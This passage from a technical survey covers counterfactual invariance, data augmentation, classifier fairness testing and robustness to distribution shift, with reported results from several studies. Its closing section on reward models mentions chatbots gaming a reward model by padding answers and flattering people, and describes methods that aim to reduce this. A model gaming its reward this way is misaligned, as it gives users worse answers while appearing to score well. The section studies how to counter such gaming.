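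Han and colleagues trained a network on simulated causal models to estimate these probabilities directly. On one benchmark, its typical error was 0.14, compared with 1.07 for assuming the outcome wouldn't change. On another, the improvement was smaller, with an error of 1.20 compared with 1.37. The method works with tables of recorded variables, so it can't show what a different X-ray or review would have looked like.

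### Editors who guess the context

For text, people can write the counterfactual version. Adding such versions to the training data, with the same label as the original, is called counterfactual data augmentation. Some researchers have swapped gendered words, while others have asked annotators to make minimal changes to a text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) note in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that minimal edits may not make a model robust because they aren't diverse enough. For example, if annotators changed the mood of reviews only by replacing adjectives, a model could learn to ignore adjectives but still rely on exclamation marks.

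Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro show that augmentation can fail even if every edit is reasonable. In their example, a program predicts whether a review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. Half of reviewers like it, and 90% of reviewers are straightforward. The other 10% are sarcastic, and write a positive text if they dislike the product and a neutral one if they like it.

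An editor who sees a positive review assumes that the reviewer likes the product, which is true 90% of the time. The editor then writes a negative version, and the program learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But for a sarcastic reviewer, the correct counterfactual is a neutral review, and this edit doesn't teach the program to treat neutral reviews like positive and negative ones.

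This example depends on the editor not seeing neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product would write one. An editor who understood this would correctly turn a neutral review into a positive one, and the program would learn to treat all three tones alike. Mouli and colleagues also give a numerical example in which seeing every input doesn't help. The input is X = Z + 2U, where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 40%, 20% and 40%.

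| Observed X | How it could have arisen | Editor's guess for Z | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Z = 1, U = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Z = −1, U = 1 (67%) or Z = 1, U = 0 (33%) | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | Z = 1, U = −1 (67%) or Z = −1, U = 0 (33%) | 1 | −3 |
| −3 | Z = −1, U = −1 | −1 | −1 |

The editor always picks the more likely explanation, so the edits pair 3 with 1 and −3 with −1. A model that reports only whether X is positive gives the same output for both members of every pair, so it passes every test the editor could devise. But in the 20% of cases where U is 0, changing Z turns 1 into −1 and reverses the output.

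Mouli and colleagues recommend giving annotators different contexts instead of letting them guess the context. One annotator might be told that the writer of a positive review liked the product, and another that the writer disliked it. The annotators should be given all the likely contexts between them, so someone has to know roughly how likely each one is for a given text.

In the numerical example, this remedy would remove all the information from the model. If we consider both explanations, 1 is also linked with −1, so all four inputs must have the same output. The flawed edits leave a model that is informative about U and whose output stays the same in 80% of cases. When exact invariance leaves only a constant predictor, as in many of Fawkes and Evans' models, approximate invariance may be more useful.

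### Generated images

Image generators can produce combinations that a camera never recorded. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, trained separate networks to generate an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape network produces a mask, m, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere. For each pixel, the final image is

m × texture + (1 − m) × background.

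Each network receives its own randomly chosen category, so an image can have the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background. ImageNet's 1,000 categories allow a billion combinations. A classifier trained on these images to identify the shape can't succeed by using the texture or background, because neither predicts the shape.

Sauer and Geiger tested this on three versions of the handwritten digits. In the training images, colours or textures were strong clues to the digit. In the test images they were random, so only the shape was useful. The table gives test accuracy, and random guessing would score 10%.

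| Training method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With ordinary generated images added | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| With counterfactual images added | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

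Ordinary generated images barely helped, so the benefit came from the new combinations, not from having more images. The comparison with IRM is less even because IRM has to learn which features are stable, whereas Sauer and Geiger specified which parts make up an image and that shape was the one that mattered.

The effect on photographs was smaller. Sauer and Geiger tested it with images that other researchers had made by placing objects from nine broad ImageNet categories on backgrounds from the same category or a random one. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way was 86.2% accurate with matching backgrounds and 78.9% accurate with random ones, a gap of 7.3 points. Adding counterfactual images reduced the gap to 3.3 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on matching backgrounds to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose only to 80.1%. The smaller gap is evidence that the classifier relies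 less on the background, but doesn't by itself show that it recognises objects better.

The method also requires a picture with one main object and a clear background. Sauer and Geiger say that this assumption fails for complex scenes and medical images. Their generator sometimes left parts of an object in the background or included a large area of sky in the texture of a distant bird. It also builds each picture from random numbers, not from a particular photograph. Its images can help train a classifier, but they can't show how the classifier would have classified a given photograph under other conditions.

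### Testing classifiers that already exist

A hospital may want to check a classifier that another organisation has trained. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, developed a way to test whether a chest X-ray classifier depends on a patient's self-reported race. Their generator compresses each X-ray into a code and alters the code to remove information about race. It then produces three versions of the X-ray, one each for Asian, Black and white patients. They apply a statistical test to the classifier's outputs for these versions.

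A test that compares only average outputs can miss a classifier's dependence on the group. If changing the group turned some positive diagnoses negative and an equal number of negative ones positive, the average would stay the same. An ordinary experiment misses the exclusive or for the same reason. Ma and colleagues use a criterion based on products of the classifier's outputs, and they prove that only invariant classifiers satisfy it if the generator works as they assume.

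They first tried the method on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true counterfactuals. They trained 1,000 classifiers and measured how often each one's prediction stayed the same when the attribute changed. The test flagged 96.1% of the classifiers whose predictions stayed the same less than 80% of the time. It also flagged 22.0% of those above 80%, which they counted as false alarms. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since a classifier whose prediction changes in 15% of cases is not counterfactually invariant. For one of the six kinds of simulated label, the test flagged about 5% of the nearly invariant classifiers, which is the rate it should have for exactly invariant ones.

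Ma and colleagues then trained 100 classifiers on each of two large collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to detect five conditions, such as fluid in the lungs. The test detected 96.3% of strongly dependent classifiers on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR, with false alarm rates of 15.3% and 14.7%. Tests based on demographic parity and on equal detection rates were less consistent and often missed classifiers that were clearly dependent.

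These results are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. Nobody knows how a real patient's X-ray would have looked if the patient had belonged to another group, so the team used the generator's own codes to decide which classifiers were truly dependent. An error in the codes could affect both the test and the standard they judged it by. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't fully capture causal effects.

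The test assumes that an X-ray is produced by the sensitive attribute, here race, and other factors that are independent of it. The generator must recover those other factors from an image and produce a new image that changes only the attribute. If the recovered factors still contain information about race, or if the generator adds marks that look like disease, the test can reject a fair classifier or accept an unfair one.

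Ma and colleagues checked the generator using AUC, a score of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network could tell real X-rays of two racial groups apart with an AUC of at least 0.96. When the generator converted images from one group to the other, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59. Another network could barely distinguish generated images from real ones, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. On CheXpert, the AUC for predicting race from the code fell from 0.89 to 0.52 after race was removed from it.

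All of these checks compare groups of images, so they have the same limitation as the independence signatures. Suppose that the severity of a lung condition, measured relative to the average, has the same symmetrical distribution in two racial groups. A correct generator would keep a patient's severity the same when it changed the group. A faulty generator might reverse its sign, turning 2 into −2. The faulty generator's images would have the right distribution for each group and could pass every check above, but it would give sick patients healthy lungs. An accurate and fair classifier would then appear to depend on race in the test.

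Ma and colleagues advise having radiologists examine individual images, which can catch this kind of error. A radiologist can see whether signs of disease are still present after the conversion, but can't check by eye whether the patient's apparent race has changed, because people can't identify race from an X-ray as neural networks can.

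## Whether counterfactual invariance improves accuracy under distribution shift

A predictor that ignores a spurious feature loses whatever accuracy the feature provided on the training data. Ignoring the feature improves accuracy under distribution shift only if the feature becomes less reliable, so the benefit of invariance depends on how the data change.

Suppose that the label Y and the nuisance variable Z are each 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and that they match in 30% of training cases. Predicting the opposite of Z is right 70% of the time. Another clue, in the part of the input that Z does not affect, is right 65% of the time, whatever the value of Z. When the two clues disagree, the prediction from Z is right more often, so a model trained for accuracy predicts the opposite of Z and scores 70%.

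| Share of cases where Y = Z | Accuracy of predicting the opposite of Z | Accuracy of ignoring Z |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 65% |
| 30% (training data) | 70% | 65% |
| 35% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 65% |

On the training data, the predictor that ignores Z is 5 points less accurate than the one that uses it. The two are equally accurate if the share of matches rises to 35%, and the predictor that ignores Z is 45 points more accurate if the share rises to 80%. But if the share falls to 20%, it is 15 points less accurate.

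### Shifts that leave the mechanisms alone

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in the hidden common cause or in which cases get into the data. For example, books might be rare in the training data and common later, or a model trained on films with at least 100 reviews might have to rate every film.

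The label frequencies have to stay fixed because they affect the accuracy of even a predictor that ignores Z. Suppose the 65% clue is right in 80% of cases with Y = 1 and 50% of cases with Y = 0. If Y = 1 became four times as common as Y = 0, the clue's accuracy would rise to 74%, even though nothing about Z had changed.

Under the conditions in the table, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected error on the training distribution also has the lowest expected error of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible distribution. This is the main theorem, and it holds when error is measured by squared error or cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers). A designer who can find this predictor therefore needs no data from the new setting.

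| Data | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | None |
| Causal, with selection | No confounding, purely spurious association |
| Causal, with confounding | No selection, purely spurious association, additive effects on the label |

In the proof for anti-causal data, the best invariant prediction is the expected label given the Z-free part of the input. By Bayes' rule, this expectation depends only on how common each label is and how often each label produces a given Z-free part, and neither changes between causally compatible distributions.

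Confounding in the causal direction is harder because the hidden cause influences the label directly and can change what the Z-free part means. In another invented example, clothes buyers like reviews that mention the price and book buyers don't. Half of the reviews of each product mention the price, whatever the reviewer's mood. The table gives the share of reviews that readers find helpful.

| | Clothes | Books | Shop with 80% clothes | Shop with 20% clothes |
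|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the price | 80% | 40% | 72% | 48% |
| Doesn't mention it | 40% | 80% | 48% | 72% |

Readers find 60% of reviews helpful in both shops, so the label frequencies are the same. But one model learns in the clothes shop to predict "helpful" when a review mentions the price. Its predictions are right 62% of the time there and 38% of the time in the bookshop, even though it is counterfactually invariant to mood in both.

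Veitch and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the hidden cause adds the same amount to the label whatever the Z-free part is. Suppose that some products raise the chance of a helpful vote by 0 percentage points, some by 10 and some by 20, for every kind of review. The best invariant prediction is then the contribution of the text plus the average contribution of the product. The average contribution of the text and the overall share of helpful reviews don't change, so the average contribution of the product can't change. But the association between mood and votes still can. For example, a shop might replace its 10-point products with equal numbers of 0-point and 20-point ones. If the 20-point products also get the most cheerful reviews, mood then predicts the votes better than before.

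The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. In the first example, it guarantees that the 65% clue is still the best choice for a predictor that must ignore Z. It doesn't guarantee that this predictor will be more accurate than one that uses Z.

### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on the two Amazon review tasks, predicting helpfulness (causal) and the "Clothing" tag (anti-causal). Z was again the star rating, reduced to high or low. They trained BERT on 58,393 reviews for helpfulness and 157,616 for the tag. In both training sets, the label matched Z in 30% of cases. They built test sets with other match rates, keeping the two values of the label equally common.

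Ordinary models relied heavily on the rating. Their accuracy fell sharply as the share of matches rose, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than guessing at 80%. Models trained with the penalty that matched the causal graph were more accurate on the shifted test sets. They were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, as expected, because they no longer used a clue that works there.

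The team created these shifts to fit the theory, so the results don't show how often real shifts have this form. The helpfulness test also departs from the theory's assumption that the relation between text and label stays fixed. The number of votes a review needed to count as helpful differed between test sets, so the same review could count as helpful in one and unhelpful in another.

The association in their other test was already in the data. In MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, annotators wrote a second sentence that contradicted the first, followed from it or did neither. They often used words such as "not" to write contradictions, so a model can predict "contradiction" whenever a negation appears. The data are anti-causal because the annotators wrote each second sentence to fit an assigned label.

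Following earlier work, the team divided the pairs into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. This measure is useful for distribution shift because, if accuracy within each group stays the same, changing the group sizes cannot bring overall accuracy below that of the worst group.

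The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty, which is wrong for anti-causal data, did not improve on ordinary training. Too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer for every pair, which reduced its worst-group accuracy to zero. Designers therefore have to choose the right penalty and tune its strength.

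### Information that is useful everywhere

A counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore everything that Z affects, even if some of it would help in every setting. Suppose that Z is the hospital, that only one of two hospitals has a scanner that detects a disease without error, and that a patient's record shows only whether there was a positive scan. A positive scan always means the patient is sick, but the same patient would have no positive scan at the other hospital, so the predictor must ignore the scan.

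If half of all patients are sick and the record contains nothing else, the invariant predictor must give everyone the same answer, so it is right half of the time. A predictor that answers "sick" after a positive scan and "healthy" otherwise is right more often in any population where the hospital with the scanner has some sick patients. If half of the sick patients are there, it is right 75% of the time. Veitch and colleagues use a more abstract version of this example to prove that the best invariant predictor doesn't always have the best worst-case performance across causally compatible distributions.

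They prove that counterfactual invariance improves accuracy under distribution shift if the conditions of the main theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. A predictor that uses Z then does better than the invariant one for some combinations of Z and Y. But a different selection rule could produce a dataset with the same values of Z and the other labels, on which that predictor would do worse. In the first example, predicting the opposite of Z is always wrong if Y always equals Z.

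This kind of optimality is mainly valuable to someone who must prepare for any causally compatible shift, including extreme ones. A designer who knew that the share of matches would stay below 35% would always do better by predicting the opposite of Z.

### Shifts that people cause on purpose

Sometimes the data change because people react to the predictor. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. A customer who learns how the insurer sets prices might install more safety features, which lowers the risk, or choose another colour, which lowers only the premium.

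As in invariant causal prediction, Kühne and colleagues look for sets of variables whose relation to the label stays the same, in this case however people change the variables they can manipulate. The direct causes of the label form one such set. The larger set they study, the stable blanket, also includes some effects of the label that people can't manipulate, and the other causes of those effects. In the example of ice cream sales, the weather is a cause and the number of wrappers in the bins is an effect that anyone can change. If nobody can alter the till's records, the stable blanket includes them as well as the weather.

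The stable blanket leaves out every effect that people can manipulate and everything downstream of it. Among all predictors that leave out these variables, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest expected error under every permitted intervention. Under the same intervention, its expected error is therefore never higher than that of a predictor that uses only the direct causes.

A predictor that uses the excluded variables may do better still. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket gives the best worst-case performance of any predictor if people can intervene strongly enough that the excluded variables add no useful information. They also give an example where this condition fails, which we restate with medical tests. Half of all patients have a disease. A hospital has two test kits, one that is always right and one that is right 90% of the time, and it can choose between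 them on any basis, including how ill a patient looks.

The disease affects which kit is used, and the hospital can manipulate that choice. The test result depends on the kit, so the stable blanket excludes both the kit and the result. Without them, a predictor can only assign every patient a 50% chance of having the disease, for an average squared error of 0.25. Another predictor could treat the perfect kit's result as certain and assign a 90% chance after a positive result from the other kit and 10% after a negative one. Its average squared error is at most 0.09, however the hospital chooses the kits. The invariant predictor is worse in every environment because the choice of kit can make the test only slightly less accurate.

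Lenders face a similar choice. In the United States, companies charge to add a borrower to a stranger's well-managed credit card account, so that the account's history appears in the borrower's credit record. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that a single shared account is enough to move 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a higher credit category, although their ability to repay hasn't changed. In 2007, the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore shared accounts, but after warnings that this might break the law, it only reduced their weight. Ignoring them would have made no measurable difference to overall accuracy, but would have significantly lowered accuracy for applicants with no more than two accounts of their own.

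The team tested their theory on a physical system, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several sensors. The task was to predict a label derived from one sensor. A simulated opponent had up to 49 settings that disturbed two other sensors, and chose the one that lowered the prediction most.

When the opponent had many settings to choose from, a predictor that used every variable had the highest error. A predictor based on the light's colour alone was more stable but less accurate than one that also used two undisturbed sensors. Selecting variables with an incomplete causal graph would have led to using colour alone, because the graph left out a suspected hidden influence on all the sensors. A method that searched for invariant sets of variables in data from three environments found the better set without a graph. Its error was lowest, or tied for lowest, once the opponent could use at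 least a tenth of the settings.

### Texts from several sources

Developers often combine data from several places, and a model can learn to use the source of a text as a clue to its label. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the relation between source and label changes, which they call provenance shift. For example, one hospital might contribute notes selected because they mentioned drug abuse. If it later sends all its notes, a model that recognises the hospital's writing style will predict drug abuse too often.

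They prove that, under assumptions similar to those of Veitch and colleagues, a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to the source has the same expected error however the relation between source and label changes, as long as the overall label frequencies stay the same. They then tested whether existing methods achieve this robustness. In the training data, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data the ratio was reversed. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, chose the best on validation data, and repeated the training five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data for some of the methods.

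| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Deaths of hospital patients | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The two methods designed to produce invariance barely improved on ordinary training, and the differences were within the variation between runs. Changing the training data to remove the association gave the best results. If each of two sources has 1,000 texts, and 200 have the label in one source and 800 in the other, downsampling keeps 200 texts for each combination of source and label, or 800 in total. Upsampling instead repeats texts from the smaller groups.

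Balancing the data works because Z no longer helps predict the label. In the first example, predicting the opposite of Z would be right only half the time on balanced data, so training would favour the clue that is right 65% of the time. Balancing also doesn't force a model to discard useful information. A model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital would still learn that a positive scan means disease.

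These results count against the available methods more than against the theorem, because the methods may not have made the models invariant. Tan and colleagues note that texts from different sources kept distinct representations, and that methods such as MMD can't easily remove the difference. With ordinary training, even the highest accuracy reached on the shifted data was well below accuracy on data like the training set, so choosing when to stop training would not have closed the gap.

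Good worst-group accuracy on data like the training set did not reliably predict good accuracy after the shift. Worst-group accuracy fell roughly linearly as the relation between source and label moved away from the one in training (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Tan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring this decline on resampled data before using a model.

The experiments covered only two sources and two labels at a time, with the training association always in the same direction. Balancing becomes harder with many sources, because the rarest combination of source and label limits how many examples remain. Balancing is impossible if a source has only one label.

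### Reward models under pressure

Training a chatbot with a reward model also creates a distribution shift. The reward model learns from one set of answers, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highest. If people preferred longer answers in the original data, the chatbot may earn higher scores by padding its answers.

Wang and colleagues tested their two MMD penalties against this bias by training chatbots from Meta's language model Llama-3 8B. They compared each chatbot's answers with those of the model its training started from. Chatbots trained with either penalty won more of these comparisons than chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit penalty on length. Stronger MMD penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, which shows less preference for length but doesn't show that those answers were better.

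Their tests on reviews measure accuracy more clearly. In these tests, mention of a topic was a misleading clue that a review was positive. The table gives accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the topic, where this clue doesn't help, averaged over three topics for each dataset.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses) | 69% | 97% | 98% |
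| IMDB (films) | 74% | 88% | 61% |
| Amazon (shoes) | 59% | 58% | 84% |

Both penalties worked very well on the Yelp reviews, but ordinary training did slightly better than the marginal penalty on shoes and much better than the conditional penalty on films. The causal signatures don't explain this pattern. Each review appeared with both the right answer and the wrong one, so the topic wasn't associated with which answer was preferred, and a reward model that always recognised the right answer could have satisfied both penalties. A developer would therefore have needed some reviews without the shortcut to choose between the penalties.

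These penalties also require developers to name each bias in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that nobody can anticipate everything a chatbot might exploit. Their reward model splits its representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make this impossible. The model must also be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, which stops it from discarding information.

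Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better chatbots on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. It is less clear why the method has this effect. If people in the training data preferred longer answers, length helps to predict their preferences. The training objective then favours keeping length in the part that determines the score, just as training a classifier can favour using green grass to recognise cows. Separating useful features from useless ones doesn't separate causes from spurious clues unless something else in the data or the design distinguishes them.

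Explicit pairs of prompts let Demir and colleagues measure the trade-off between invariance and helpfulness more directly. They first trained a small language model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. It treated different races and genders almost identically, but it wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but less invariant. On new prompts that didn't mention people, their four methods for encouraging invariance reached about the same reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. All four slowed the growth of the differences between groups, but none prevented it.

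One of these methods required the model to give each next word similar probabilities under both prompts. The model did well on benchmarks with fixed answers, such as yes or no, but much worse when other language models judged its free-form answers. Its answers to the two prompts would begin alike and then diverge, or one would include an unnecessary remark about the person's race or gender.
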